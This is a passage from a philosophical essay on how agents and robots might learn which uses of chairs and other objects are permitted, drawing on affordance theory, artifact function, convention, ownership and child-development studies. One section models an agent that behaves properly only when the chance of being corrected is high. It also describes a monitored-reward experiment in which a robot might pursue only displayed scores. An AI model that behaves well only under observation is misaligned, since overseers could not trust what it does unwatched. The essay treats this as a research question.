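So the reply refutes the broad claim that no experience could reveal permission, but it does so by dropping the condition that P must not affect what the agent observes. The agent now learns about permission from a person's objection, and the chair's behaviour under load adds nothing. An agent built only to notice whether it has stayed upright would miss the objection even if Ben shouted at it. To learn from people, it must also recognise that they are present and tell a complaint from a greeting, which is a different problem from learning what holds its weight.

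### When nobody is watching

Learning to avoid a bad reaction is also not the same as learning that a use is wrong. Suppose an agent gains b from sitting down and loses c if someone corrects it. If p is the probability of a correction, the predicted utility of sitting is

U = b − pc

The agent sits whenever p is less than b/c. If a scolding is ten times as bad as a rest is good, the agent will use the antique chair as soon as the chance of a scolding drops below 10%. The couple in Verona who waited for the guard to leave before posing with the crystal-covered chair seem to have predicted the social consequences quite well and used that prediction to decide when to pose.

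Liao and Holz could answer that predicted utility depends on the actor's goals, and that a decent person has the goal of not wronging others. Their theory allows for that goal, but the actor would still need to know which uses would wrong others, including uses that nobody will discover. Predicting how people will react is not enough to settle that.

An experiment by Mohammedalamen and Bowling shows that an agent can still behave well when unobserved. Their simulated robot looks after eight plants on a 10-by-10 grid. It earns 1 point for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It sees these scores only if it asks for monitoring, and it loses 0.2 points each time it asks.

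The researchers compared three ways of handling the missing scores. A robot that counted them as zero ended up asking for monitoring all the time. One that learned only from the scores it saw asked for monitoring whenever it watered a plant. A third learned to predict the scores the monitor would have shown and acted on those predictions, so it soon stopped asking and went on watering properly.

This largely answers the worry about empty rooms, because the researchers defined the robot's task as earning the true score whether or not anyone displays it. Someone else could use the same feedback to train a robot to pursue only displayed scores. The two robots could behave identically under constant monitoring, so corrections recorded only under supervision would not show which kind of robot one had.

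Such predictions can also fail. Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that their agents sometimes extended what they had learned to situations where it did not apply. For example, a robot might enter the second room while everybody is out, after Ben has corrected it for using the right-hand chair in the first room. If it predicts reactions from the chairs' appearance and positions, it will avoid Ana's chair, which it is allowed to use, and sit in Ben's.

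The proposed remedy is to train several models of the reward, draw a sample of them and choose the behaviour that does best on average under the few that give it the lowest reward. This makes a robot cautious in unfamiliar situations, where the models tend to disagree. But the second room looks exactly like the first, so the models would probably agree and all be wrong.

### Exceptions in ten thousand photographs

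The argument shows that what an object physically allows can differ from what one may do with it, but not how often. *Learning to Act Properly* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives a rough idea of the frequency. Its dataset, ADE-Affordance, uses 10,000 photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes in which earlier annotators had outlined the objects. It covers sitting, running and grasping.

Online workers first listed typical actions for 150 classes of object, producing a lookup table that pairs bottles with grasping, for instance, and floors with sitting and running. Annotators then marked exceptions in the photographs, where a person could not or should not take an action that the object normally allows. A chair with a purse on it is an exception because somebody has probably reserved it. Each action-object pair has one of seven labels.

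| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | One can take the action |
| Firmly negative | One can never take it with this class of object, as with grasping the sky |
| Object non-functional | The object has lost some of its original function |
| Physical obstacle | Something blocks the action |
| Socially awkward | The action is not proper |
| Socially forbidden | The action is strictly forbidden |
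| Dangerous | The action would harm the agent or others |

For each exception, the annotators also wrote a reason and a likely consequence. For example, if someone thinks of grasping another person's purse while she is holding it, the reason not to might be that one cannot take other people's property, and the consequence might be going to jail. The reason still applies if the thief is never caught.

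Exceptions turned out to be common.

| | Sit | Run | Grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with at least one exception | 52.2% | 77.5% | 22.7% |
| Exceptions among objects whose class normally allows the action | 23.2% | 41.7% | 13.0% |

So 23.2% of the objects that people could normally sit on were exceptions in their particular scene. Permission was the problem for at most that share, because the exceptions also include broken objects and physical obstacles, which are failures of affordance, and dangers, which may be failures of affordance or of permission. Chuang and colleagues report that social awkwardness made up a larger share of the exceptions for sitting and grasping than for running, where obstacles were more frequent. The photographs were also not a random sample of daily life, since the researchers picked those that contained the most relevant classes of object.

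They then tested how well a program could predict the labels, averaging its accuracy across the seven labels so that a rare label counted as much as a common one. For sitting, looking up the object's class scored 0.281. The lookup table can give only two of the seven answers, positive and firmly negative, so it could score at most 2/7, or 0.286. It was therefore right about almost all the ordinary cases and missed every exception.

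A neural network that took account of the scene scored 0.461. It passed information between objects whose outlines touched, so its prediction for a chair could depend on a purse on top of it. Even if it was perfect on the two ordinary labels, it must have averaged at least 24.5% on the five kinds of exception. A version that did not pass information between objects scored 0.428, so most of the improvement over the lookup table came from elsewhere, presumably the appearance of the object and the scene and training on labelled exceptions. The network learned without any physical trial, from 8,011 photographs in which people had marked what was wrong.

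Both scores depended on outlines and class names that people had supplied. When the programs had to find and identify the objects themselves, the lookup table scored 0.098 and the network 0.162, even on an easier test limited to the 60 classes that the object detector could recognize.

These results date from 2017 and don't show what AI models can do now. In newer tests, the model often has to decide what to do. *NormAct* (2026), one of several that *AIRIS* (2026) lists, gives an agent an ordinary goal and checks whether its plan also respects an unstated norm, such as leaving other people's belongings alone.

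## The view that makers decide what a thing is for

Wu and colleagues relabelled one chair model as a non-chair because it had no seat. Most people would call it a broken chair and think it could be mended. Mending makes sense only if the object is supposed to do something it currently cannot. On the view that makers decide what a thing is for, the object's history determines what it is supposed to do. Somebody made it to hold a sitter, or people kept producing things like it because they held sitters, and it keeps this intended function even when broken.

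Philosophers who think a thing's history determines what it is for disagree about which part of that history counts. Some go by what the maker intended, and others by the long history of copying that led people to make another one.

### What earlier copies did

In the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* describes it, a thing's direct proper function is an effect that earlier things of its kind had and that helps explain why they were reproduced. Earlier chairs held sitters, so buyers wanted more chairs and furniture makers copied them. Holding a sitter is therefore the proper function of a new chair before anybody has sat on it. Millikan applies the same definition to living things. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping kept earlier animals alive long enough to have young, and a heart that has stopped still has that function.

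A chair that leaves the factory with a cracked leg has the same ancestry as a sound one, so it has the same function but fails to perform it. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker thinks any account of technical artefacts must allow for this kind of failure. People make these objects to reach practical goals, and they can fail to reach them.

Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, argues against equating function with present use or present capacity. According to one survey, only one paper clip in ten ends up holding papers together, but paper clips are still for holding papers. The fire extinguisher in Eaton's kitchen has never put out a fire, but that is still its function. A spoon with a hole in it can scrub pots as well as ever, but it is broken, and it would be odd to call it that if its function were whatever it can still do.

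On this view, it is hard to discover an object's function by handling it. Eaton imagines an archaeologist from Mars who finds two almost identical objects on a ruined Earth. By measuring them, she can rule out that they were trousers or tyres, but she can't determine what they were for. An agent that has only pushed, lifted and sat on things is in much the same position.

The first object of a new kind has no ancestors, so Millikan adds a derived proper function, which an object gets from whatever produced it. A chameleon may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has ever shown, but the mechanism that produced the shade has the function of matching the animal to its surroundings, so the shade is for camouflage. In Millikan's theory, intentions likewise have the function of producing whatever will achieve the person's purpose. If an inventor builds a new sort of chair for people to sit on,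 that is its function even if it collapses under the first sitter.

### Guessing what the maker had in mind

The psychologist Paul Bloom (1996) argued that people cannot be sorting artifacts into kinds by shape or use alone. A beanbag chair does not look much like other chairs, and if people used every flatiron in the world as a doorstop, we still would not want to classify flatirons as doorstops. On Bloom's intentional-historical theory, people count an object as a chair if they can infer that somebody successfully made it intending it to be a chair. Shape and use are evidence of that intention. The theory explains why people would not count the trash can that Stark and Bowyer's program accepted as a chair, since its shape is much better explained by someone's wanting a bin.

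Bloom and Millikan might disagree about a chair that never had a seat. Millikan can call it a defective copy. Bloom requires the maker to have succeeded, and a maker who left out the seat arguably did not. If the seat fell out later, both would call it a chair.

In *The Essence of Artifacts*, Kelemen and Carey (2007) defend a similar view, which they call a version of the design stance. Somebody designs a coffee mug to hold a hot drink, and that purpose explains why it is open at the top, closed at the bottom and not made of ice. The same features let it hold pencils, but holding pencils is not why it exists.

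Some of the evidence is awkward for both theories. Malt and Johnson (1992) described a rubber sphere with a large suction cup, pulled by a team of dolphins, which a company made and sold to carry people over water for work or recreation. Participants did not think it was a boat, despite its stated purpose. Kelemen and Carey reply that the participants probably did not believe anyone would design a boat that way when better designs exist. This is plausible for the dolphins, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a defender can attribute any inconvenient answer to disbelief. People also call something a chair if it looks like one, even when they learn that its maker meant it to be a plant stand. Disbelief explains this finding less well, because that purpose is not hard to believe.

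### Instructions for sitting down

The philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas begin with actions rather than objects. A use plan is a plan for reaching a goal by using one or more objects, and in their view designers mainly construct such plans and communicate them to users. Vermaas and Houkes explain in *Developing plans of use* that when a plan calls for an object that does not exist yet, designers also describe that object. The plan for a folding chair might be to open the frame until it locks, stand it on level ground, turn round and sit. The chair's function is the capacity that makes this plan work, and the designer needs good grounds to believe the chair has it.

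Hardly anyone has read instructions for a chair. In *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, Houkes (2008) argues that the use-plan analysis can accommodate unread manuals, unknown designers and creative uses. Part of the answer is that users also pass plans to one another, so a child can learn to open a folding chair by watching a parent.

A person uses an object properly by following the designer's plan and improperly by departing from it. Whether the use is sensible is a separate matter. The chapter *Use plans* gives effectiveness and efficiency as the main standards for judging a plan. Standing on a sturdy kitchen chair to change a light bulb is improper, but it may be both effective and efficient.

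A use can be improper in this sense and still be permitted. The owner of a chair may stand on it, although that is an improper use, while a burglar who sits on it is using it properly without permission. Effectiveness and efficiency do not determine whether a use is permitted, because they concern only how well a plan achieves its goal. Moving a stranger's coat and taking the seat is a quick and reliable way to sit down, even though the coat marks the seat as taken.

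### A teapot for watering flowers

If these theories describe how people think, people should side with the maker when an object's original purpose conflicts with its current use. In *Developmental changes within the core of artifact concepts*, Matan and Carey (2001) told participants stories about objects made for one purpose but now used for another. For example, an object was made for brewing tea but was now used for watering flowers, and participants had to decide whether it was a teapot or a watering can.

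Adults and 6-year-olds tended to go by the object's original function and call it a teapot. The 4-year-olds did not, and their answers depended partly on which function the story mentioned first. To explain their answers, adults and 6-year-olds referred to the object's origin, but the 4-year-olds almost never did.

Adults show the same preference when they judge what an object is for. Kelemen and Carey describe studies in which adults considered an object made for exercising backs but used every day for stretching clothes. The adults judged that it was for exercising backs.

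A use shared by many people is a harder test of this view than one household watering its flowers from a teapot. Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009) asked 4-year-olds, 6-year-olds and adults about the function of objects that were designed for one use but currently had another, including cases where many people shared the current use. Adults chose the designed function, while neither group of children showed a clear preference, even when the current use was widespread. Defeyter and colleagues concluded that, as children develop, they use different information to judge an object's function than to decide what kind of thing it is. This may explain why 6-year-olds followed the maker's intention when naming the teapot but not when judging what these objects were for.

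Siegel and Callanan (2007) are also known for stressing conventional use, but later researchers cite their study as evidence that design matters. Kelemen, Seston and St Georges (2012) list it among studies in which 4- to 6-year-olds considered the designer's intentions when deciding an object's name or function. Fong (2024) cites it as evidence that adults identify an artifact by its original function, so that an old mug full of pencils is still a mug.

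Psychologists disagree about when children start to think that makers decide what a thing is for. Studies listed by Kelemen and colleagues suggest that 4- to 6-year-olds generally do, but Defeyter and German (2003) concluded from problem-solving experiments that 5-year-olds treat any goal a user might have as an object's function. They concluded that by age 7, children take the function to be the typical or intended use. Kelemen and Carey report that even 2-year-olds, after watching an adult use a new tool once, treat it as "for" that job and avoid using it for others. These children have seen only a user, so a child could learn this habit without any idea of a designer.

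The adult results are more consistent, and they support the view that makers decide what a thing is called and what it is for. But these experiments did not test whether people think it is acceptable to water flowers with a teapot. Someone can insist that the object is a teapot and still accept that use. Children's protests when someone misuses an object bear more directly on which uses are acceptable.

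### When a new use takes over

The philosopher Beth Preston thinks accounts of this kind give designers too much credit. Plates are for serving food, but people also put them under potted plants or stack them to press water out of tofu, and they work equally well for these jobs. She also denies that the maker's intention comes first. People intend to make plates because they live in a culture that already has plates, so the same social process reproduces both the plates and the intentions.

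A new use can displace the one the designer had in mind. Eaton gives the example of the cigarette lighter socket in cars, which now serves mainly as a power outlet for portable devices. The lighter is typically an optional extra. Thomas Edison expected people to use his phonograph for dictation, talking books for the blind and recording the last words of the dying, and thought of music almost last. If the inventor's intention fixed the function permanently, playing music would have been a secondary use of the phonograph throughout the twentieth century.

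A defender of intentions can reply that later makers have intentions too. Car makers now fit the socket knowing that drivers will plug in phones, so charging a phone is a use that the maker of a new socket intended. Makers still decide what the socket is for, even though its inventor no longer does. On this view, the socket in a 1975 car is still for a lighter, and a driver who charges a phone from it is repurposing it. That seems an acceptable description, as it does for the mug full of pencils.

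But the reply does not explain why the makers changed their minds. Presumably they did so because drivers had already started using the socket differently. Eaton's selection account explains this better because it relies on history without treating intentions as decisive. A new use becomes a function once people reproduce or maintain the thing because of that use. Breeders originally selected basset hounds for long ears that trap scent, but in the United States they now do so mainly because the ears are cute, so the ears' function has changed even though their shape has not. Likewise, a houseful of flatirons used to prop doors open are still irons, but if a foundry started casting them to sell as doorstops, the new ones would be for holding doors.

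This concedes quite a lot to Preston, who also uses Millikan's direct proper functions and rejects only the derived ones. They still disagree about things that have never worked. A failed prototype has no successful ancestors, and neither does a fertility charm, although people have copied such charms for centuries. We naturally say that both are for something, and the maker's intention explains this where a record of success cannot. So intention seems necessary to explain what failed inventions are for, while the history of copying mostly explains what an ordinary chair is for.

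### Making a use visible and blocking others

Makers can build hints about a use plan into the object. Donald Norman, who introduced the term "affordance" to design, writes in *Affordances and Design* that he should have called it "perceived affordance", because designers care more about what users think they can do than about what they can actually do. All computer screens afford touching, but only some respond to it, and users need to know which ones do. A chair maker's job is easier because a level surface at knee height already looks like a place to sit.

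Norman also distinguishes three kinds of constraint. A physical constraint makes an action impossible, as when a cursor cannot move off the screen. A logical constraint lets the user infer what remains, so someone who must click on five places but sees only four will look for another. A cultural constraint is a convention that a group has learned. Users drag a scroll bar down to see what is further down the page, but some early programs used the opposite rule.

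An agent could learn the scroll bar convention by trial, because the software moves the text up when the agent drags the bar down. No such mechanism enforces a sticker that gives disabled passengers priority for a train seat, so the agent has to learn what the sticker means from people or by reading it.

Many public benches have armrests or metal bars at intervals along the seat, a physical constraint that lets an adult sit between them but not lie down. Critics call this hostile architecture when the aim is to stop homeless people from sleeping there. Armrests also help some older people stand up, and a maker may have added them for either reason or both.

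A humanoid robot that tried the bench would learn that it could not lie down. If it also knew that makers usually shape things for a reason, it could infer that the bench's maker probably meant people to sit in separate places. It could not tell from the bars alone whether the maker wanted to prevent sleeping or to help people get up. It also would not know whether people may lie on the undivided bench across the path. Nobody can lie on the divided bench, so nobody is corrected for doing it, and a robot that relies on corrections would have none to learn from there.

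The robot would also be wrong to assume that makers block every use they disapprove of. Nothing in the design of an ordinary chair stops a person from throwing it through a window. Even when a maker blocks a use, the maker may have no authority over the person who wants it. Someone who buys a divided bench for a private garden is free to saw off the bars and sleep on it.

### What the same design leaves open

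Knowing what an object is for gives people some guidance on how to use it. Scheele (2006), in *Social Norms in Artefact Use*, argues that proper functions provide what he calls institutional reasons for use. He builds on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. For example, a guest who sees that a chair is for sitting on might not even consider whether it would make good firewood. But Scheele treats the norms that come from proper functions as only some of those that apply to the user. Many others come from the social setting in which people use the object.

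A use plan can include a step about permission. The plan for a theatre seat is to buy a ticket, find the seat with the matching number and sit down. This plan is the same for every seat and performance, so a spectator who knows it still has to check the ticket to learn which seat they may use.

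## The view that convention and ownership decide how a thing may be used

A theatre ticket entitles its holder to a particular seat for one evening because the theatre sold it on those terms and the rest of the audience respects them. On this view, permission to use a thing generally depends on ownership and convention in the same way. Convention covers a whole kind of thing, as when everyone in a town treats benches as places to sit. Ownership lets one person or body make the final decision, within limits, about how a particular thing may be used.

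### "One sits on chairs"

Gibson thought it was a mistake to separate the natural environment from the artificial one, because people make artifacts out of natural substances and all animals live in the same world. He therefore described what a chair affords in much the same terms as what a rock affords. Costall (2012), in *Canonical affordances in context*, thinks Gibson missed that a chair is for sitting on even when nobody is sitting on it, or when somebody is standing on it to change a light bulb. Costall puts this impersonally, as "one sits on chairs".

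The statement that chairs are for sitting on expresses a norm, which newcomers learn from people who already know it. It isn't a prediction, because a person who stands on a chair does not refute it, and it isn't an order to sit down. An earlier writer had called such uses "preferred affordances", but Costall objects that this does not capture their institutional character. A person's lifelong preference for sitting on the floor does not change what chairs are for.

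Gibson's theory relates one agent to one object, and Costall argues that no canonical affordance can be understood from that pair alone. Gibson's critics had already pointed out that a stranger to postal systems could not work out the use of his postbox just by looking at it. Costall adds that artifacts depend on other objects and on events. He describes archaeology students from Copenhagen who excavated the campsite of the Roskilde rock festival. They found plenty of beer cans and used condoms, a few food wrappers and one hash pipe, all with fairly definite uses. They wrote, "We cannot see the music in the festival's soil", and were struck most by the absence of the event that had brought these things together.

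"One sits on chairs" is still a statement about chairs in general. It is true of chairs in museums and kitchens, of Ana's chair, which anyone may use, and of Ben's chair, which nobody may use. So a canonical affordance is a norm, but a visitor cannot learn from it which chairs are available. Costall also describes the newcomer's task as finding out an object's "intended function", which leaves unclear how much the community decides and how much the maker does.

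### Flags, churches and a chair in a gallery

The philosopher Amie Thomasson holds that the maker of what she calls a public artifact intends other people to recognise it as subject to certain norms, as Juvshik explains in *On the Social Nature of Artifacts*. These norms concern how people should regard, use and treat the object, and can specify who should do so and in what context. A flag and a rag may be the same piece of cloth, but cleaning pots with the flag violates the norms for treating it. People behave differently in churches and shopping malls, and even within one church, the adults may have to stay in the chapel while the children go to the basement for Sunday school.

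These norms come closer to permission than Costall's do because they can depend on the person and the occasion. Thomasson also gives a role to what an object was intended to be. Pearce (2016), in *Collective intentionality and the social status of artifactual kinds*, quotes her contrast between money and chairs. For something to be money, it must be the sort of thing that people collectively regard as money, but an individual chair must itself have been intended as a chair.

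Tomi (2020), in *Some Issues Regarding Artifacts*, imagines an artist who exhibits an ordinary chair in a gallery. A theory like Thomasson's could say that the chair has become a work of art, or that it is now both an artwork and a chair that the artist is using improperly. Either way, the gallery's norms forbid a visitor from sitting on the chair, though the visitor could have sat on it when it was in the artist's kitchen.

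Juvshik goes further than Thomasson and argues that some artifacts owe their kind to a group's acceptance alone, without a successful intention by the maker. In other cases, acceptance adds to what the maker intended, as with the Pieterskerk in Leiden, an example he takes from Scheele. This Gothic church became a semi-public event hall after a transfer of ownership and some changes of contract. The only alteration to the building was the removal of the pews, so an agent with a detailed physical map of the church would have had almost nothing to update.

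### X counts as Y in context C

The philosopher John Searle gives a general formula for such changes in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995): X counts as Y in context C. X is something physical, and Y is a status people collectively accept it as having. A status function is a function the object can perform only because people accept that status. *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* (Miller 2005) describes Searle's book as aiming to show how social reality can be accommodated to physical reality.

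Searle illustrates the idea with a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. At first the wall has a physical function, because it is high enough to keep intruders out. Over the years it crumbles to a line of stones that anyone could step over. The line can still keep intruders out if people accept it as a boundary, and it then has a status function.

The formula fits many of the signs that reserve a seat.

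| X | Y | C |
|---|---|---|
| A printed slip | The right to a numbered seat | This theatre, tonight |
| A coat on a chair | A temporary claim to the chair | A reading room, during a short absence |
| A teasel on a chair | A ban on sitting there | A historic house open to visitors |

An object has a conventional status only in the right context. A coat left on a chair can mark the chair as taken, but a coat on a cloakroom hook does not reserve any chair. Similarly, a teasel placed on a chair can mean that sitting there is forbidden, but it has no such meaning when it is growing in a field.

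A status also lasts only as long as people continue to accept it. Thomasson discusses the Polish philosopher Roman Ingarden, who held that a cultural object such as a church depends on a community's attitudes for its continued existence as well as its origin. A boundary would likewise lapse if everybody forgot it, even if the stones were still there. The formula does not specify how many people must accept a status, what happens when they disagree, or why anyone ought to respect it.

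### Can an affordance be right or wrong?

If there are norms for using a chair, affordances themselves may seem normative. The philosopher Anthony Chemero defended a version of this claim in 2009. He takes an affordance to be a relation between an animal's abilities and features of its environment. Sugar always dissolves in water under the right conditions, but a person can stumble even on ground that is ideal for walking. Abilities therefore have a standard of success, which Chemero thinks affordances inherit.

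*Are affordances normative?* (Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo, 2016) replies that affordances have no criteria of correctness. Using an affordance can be right or wrong, but only relative to an established social practice. Heras Escribano's thesis, *Affordances* (2015), gives the arguments at length. One is that Chemero confuses perceiving an affordance with acting on it. A footballer may see that she can kick a ball and then miss it because of a muscle problem. Her kick failed, but she was still right that the ball was kickable.

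Heras Escribano also argues that perception of affordances leaves no room for error in the usual sense. On this account, the adult in Gibson's example who walks into a closed glass door has not misclassified anything. The light reaching his eyes lacked the information that there was a barrier, and a little dirt on the glass would have supplied it. This is the weakest of the arguments, and Heras Escribano admits that its strength is open to debate. He discusses the psychologist Sverker Runeson, who disagreed and pointed to a distorted room in which people look like giants or dwarfs depending on where they stand.

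The remaining argument comes from Wittgenstein. Anyone who follows a rule must be able to tell what is correct from what merely seems correct to them. Heras Escribano thinks this distinction requires a community, because someone who makes up rules alone can always interpret them so that whatever he did was right. But solitary animals use affordances too, so an affordance cannot itself be a rule. Chemero might answer that a solitary monkey can be corrected when a branch breaks under it. Heras Escribano would call that a failure rather than an error, because the monkey has no concept of doing something incorrectly.

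His example from football shows what he means by a social practice. Near the opponents' goal, the right thing to do with a kickable ball is usually to shoot. But suppose a team has already won the league and the coach wants one of its players to finish as the top scorer. She tells the others to pass to that player even when they could score themselves. The ball is still just as kickable, but a teammate who shoots instead of passing does the wrong thing.

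The dispute affects whether we say that a solitary animal can make mistakes, and whether a theory of perception has to explain norms. It matters little for permission, because Chemero's standard concerns whether an action succeeds. Even if he is right, a visitor who sat on a museum's antique chair without wobbling would meet that standard and still break the museum's rule. If Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo are right, that rule belongs to a social practice, and the chair's affordance contains no rule. On both accounts, a robot could know that it is able to sit on the chair without knowing whether it is allowed to.

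Costall calls canonical affordances normative and locates the norm in a network of people and objects. His wording sounds like Chemero's position, but he places the norm close to where Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo do. They differ from him mostly over whether a convention should be called an "affordance". The name matters to an engineer only if it leads them to think that a robot could perceive the convention by looking at the chair.

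People often follow norms as smoothly as if they saw them. *The normativity of affordances* (Heras-Escribano, 2019) discusses how we keep a suitable distance from others in an elevator without deliberating. That ease presumably comes from long practice among other people, and it doesn't show that the distance is a physical fact about elevators.

### Four rights over a folding chair

Because of ownership, a person may be allowed to do different things with objects that are governed by the same conventions. Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights because the law can divide those rights among different people. The bundle includes the rights to use a thing, to exclude others from it, to lend it and to destroy it. A person can have or lack each of these four rights, so there are 16 possible combinations. Ana, for example, could have a different combination for each of four identical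 folding chairs.

| Ana's connection with the chair | Use it | Exclude others | Lend it | Destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She bought it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She hired it for the weekend on terms that forbid lending | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| She is sitting on it at a public meeting | Yes | Only while she keeps her place | No | No |
| She is storing it for a neighbour, who asked her not to use it | No | Yes | No | No |

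In the last row, Ana may keep everyone else off a chair that she may not sit on herself, which is the reverse of what we might expect. An agent that tracked only whether she "has" a chair would get this wrong. An agent would also be wrong to infer one right from another, since a borrower who has sat on a chair every day for a month with the owner's permission has not gained permission to burn it.

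Even full owners can't always do what they like with their property. The owner of a historic house can live in it and turn visitors away, but may still need official consent to demolish it. Unlike a promise between two friends, an owner's rights may also have to be respected by people who have never met the owner.

Ownership is conventional in Searle's sense, because a bill of sale counts as proof of a transfer only where people accept it as proof. But once a community has the institution of ownership, owners can make exceptions to other conventions for their own things. Chairs are conventionally for sitting on, but Ana can tell her guests not to sit on one she has just glued, without having to change the town's idea of chairs. If she says nothing, the usual convention applies, and guests don't need to ask before sitting on each chair.

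Convention and ownership together account for most of the eight places to sit considered earlier, but they account less well for the sleeping dog and the stranger's lap. For example, sitting on a dog would be wrong even if it had no owner and everyone in town did it.

### What toddlers object to

Small children rely on people to learn what a tool is for. Casler and Kelemen (2005), in *Young children's rapid learning about artifacts*, contrast 2-year-olds, who can tie a new tool to one job after seeing it used once, with captive tool-using monkeys. Casler and Kelemen (2007), in *Reasoning about artifacts at 24 months*, taught 24-month-olds about two new, physically equivalent tools. The habit of reserving a tool for one job seems to develop during the third year. According to Phillips, Seston and Kelemen (2012), children of two and a half avoid using a tool for a task other than the one they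 were shown, but children who have just turned 2 do not.

Children learn what a tool is for from a demonstration only if it looks deliberate. DiYanni and Kelemen (2008) describe an experiment in which 3-year-olds saw a person operate a light box with one of two tools that looked different but worked equally well. If the person used the tool on purpose, the children kept returning to it and treated it as being only for the box. They formed no such link if the use was accidental. Since either tool would have worked, the children must have been learning from what the person meant to do rather than from the physical result.

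Phillips and colleagues also report that children extended their judgements about a tool to absent people in a new situation. This is close to the impersonal "one" in Costall's sentence. A child who expects someone in another room to use the tool for the same box has something more like a convention than a personal habit.

Children can expect an object to be used in a certain way without thinking other uses are wrong. In *Toddlers view artifact function normatively*, Casler, Terziyan and Greene (2009) therefore taught 32 children aged 2 and 3 the functions of six artifacts, some familiar and some new, then observed their reactions as a puppet used the artifacts, sometimes in atypical ways. The researchers regard these reactions as the first evidence that toddlers are aware of right and wrong ways to use an object, and do not just track what other people regularly do.

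An owner is free to use a spoon as a shoehorn, so a child who protests at odd uses might know the convention but nothing about permission. A better test of permission would keep the action the same and vary who owns the object, as Rossano, Rakoczy and Tomasello did in *Young children's understanding of violations of property rights* (2011). Children aged 2 and 3 watched an actor take an object for himself or try to throw it away. The object belonged to the actor, the child or a third person.

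Both age groups protested often when the object was their own. Only the 3-year-olds protested more over a third person's object than over the actor's own. The 2-year-olds may therefore have protested only because they wanted to keep a toy, but the 3-year-olds had nothing to lose when they protested on someone else's behalf. They also distinguished between physically similar acts by who owned the object, as the folding chairs example requires.

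In *Young Children Give Priority to Ownership When Judging Who Should Use an Object* (2014), Neary and Friedman asked children about people who wanted the same object. Young children also favoured the owner over the person who was already using it. A child can see who is holding a crayon, but has to have heard or remembered something about its past to know whose it is.

These studies support the view as a description of how people think about permission, and they suggest that much of this thinking develops by about age 3. They do not show that the conventions children defend are good, since a toddler would probably defend an arbitrary rule just as firmly if an adult had presented it as the way things are done.

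### Climbers who disagree

Juvshik discusses another of Scheele's cases, a metal climbing device called a figure-eight. Manufacturers made it for abseiling, or sliding down a rope under control. Climbers then began to use it for belaying as well, where one person controls the rope that will catch a partner's fall. In both uses, the device works by putting friction on the rope. But in belaying it can lever against the metal clip that holds it, and if the force falls on the clip's lock, the lock can break.

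Some climbers think this risk is unacceptable, and others think it is well within the margin of error. Most don't care about the argument and copy the people around them. A sizeable majority belay with the device, and some manufacturers have started selling it for both purposes. Scheele concludes that the device really has become a belaying device, because the community of users, makers and sellers treats it as one.

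That may settle what the device is, but a climber at the foot of a cliff wants to know whether to belay with it today. At an indoor wall, the owner can forbid it whatever the community thinks. On a cliff with no such owner, the natural person to ask is the partner on the other end of the rope, who would be the one to fall. The partner has a say because their body is at risk, a reason that depends on neither convention nor ownership.

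A defender of the view could say that a convention does not require agreement. *An Alternative to “Rules” in Practice Approaches to Distinguishing Art Kinds* (2019) rejects the idea that shared norms consist of rules or agreements. It replaces them with what the philosopher of science Joseph Rouse calls "mutual normative accountability", which roughly means that participants in a practice hold one another answerable for what they do. On this account, climbers who criticise each other's belaying belong to one practice even though they disagree. This explains how a norm can persist despite disagreement, but it gives no way to decide which side to follow.

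Disagreement between separate groups is easier to handle. Juvshik mentions Thomasson's imagined case of Americans who adopt Chinese chopsticks purely as hair ornaments. The same pair of sticks can be cutlery in one place and jewellery in another, and each group can follow its own convention without contradicting the other. Searle's formula allows for this, since the context C can be a place. The difficulty arises when both groups share a place. A host can decide which convention applies at home, but nobody has that authority in a public park.

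### A seat on a bus in Montgomery

On 1 December 1955, a bus driver in Montgomery, Alabama, ordered Rosa Parks, a Black seamstress, to give up her seat to a white passenger. She refused, and the police arrested her. The seat could hold her, and its maker had built it for passengers. But segregation was the local custom, the law backed it, and the company that owned the bus enforced it. In Searle's terms, the seat counted as reserved for white passengers in the context of a Montgomery bus once the driver gave the order.

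If convention and ownership decide how a thing may be used, it seems that Rosa Parks was not allowed to stay in her bus seat. A defender can accept this and reply that the view explains only what the authorities permitted, not what was right. This distinction is reasonable, and historians rely on it when they say that Black passengers "were not allowed" to sit at the front. But someone who asks "may I sit here?" usually wants to know what to do, and being told the local rule may not be enough for that.

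A defender of the view could also reply that the city had no authority to make such a rule, so it never really withdrew permission. The following year, federal courts held that segregation on the buses violated the US Constitution, so the defender can appeal from a local convention to a higher one. That appeal works only where the higher convention is better. If the Constitution had allowed segregation, the rule would have been no less unjust, but the defender would have needed a moral standard that did not come from convention to say that the city lacked authority.

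Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, argues that because people's beliefs partly constitute their institutions and artifacts, people are protected from certain kinds of ignorance and error about them. They can still be wrong about whether an institution is good. For example, officials in Montgomery were badly wrong to reserve bus seats for white passengers, even though they could hardly have been mistaken about which seats they had reserved.

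The same problem affects ownership. Laws have at times let people own other human beings, but even full legal ownership gave the owner no moral claim to use them. Ordinary objects raise milder versions of the problem, such as a painting that a museum bought in good faith but that earlier owners had sold under threat.

A robot that learned what is allowed by watching people be corrected on buses in Montgomery in 1955 would have learned to enforce segregation. In *Towards Social Identity in Socio-Cognitive Agents*, Rato, Mascarenhas and Prada (2020) separate what an object makes possible, such as using a book as a cup holder, from what is appropriate in a social context. They also argue that an artificial agent should be free to decide whether to follow a social norm, and should balance such pressures against its own preferences. That freedom would let a robot refuse to move a passenger from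 her seat, but it would also let a robot take a seat with a stranger's coat on it because it preferred to sit down. The agent would therefore also need some way to recognise which norms deserve to be broken.

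## The view that common use shows permitted use

On the view that common use shows permitted use, an observer can infer what people are allowed to do from what they usually do, because people mostly keep to what is allowed. A new employee could therefore learn which office chairs they may sit in by watching for a morning. People take the chairs around the meeting table without asking, only the director sits behind the director's desk, and nobody sits in the designer chair in the lobby.

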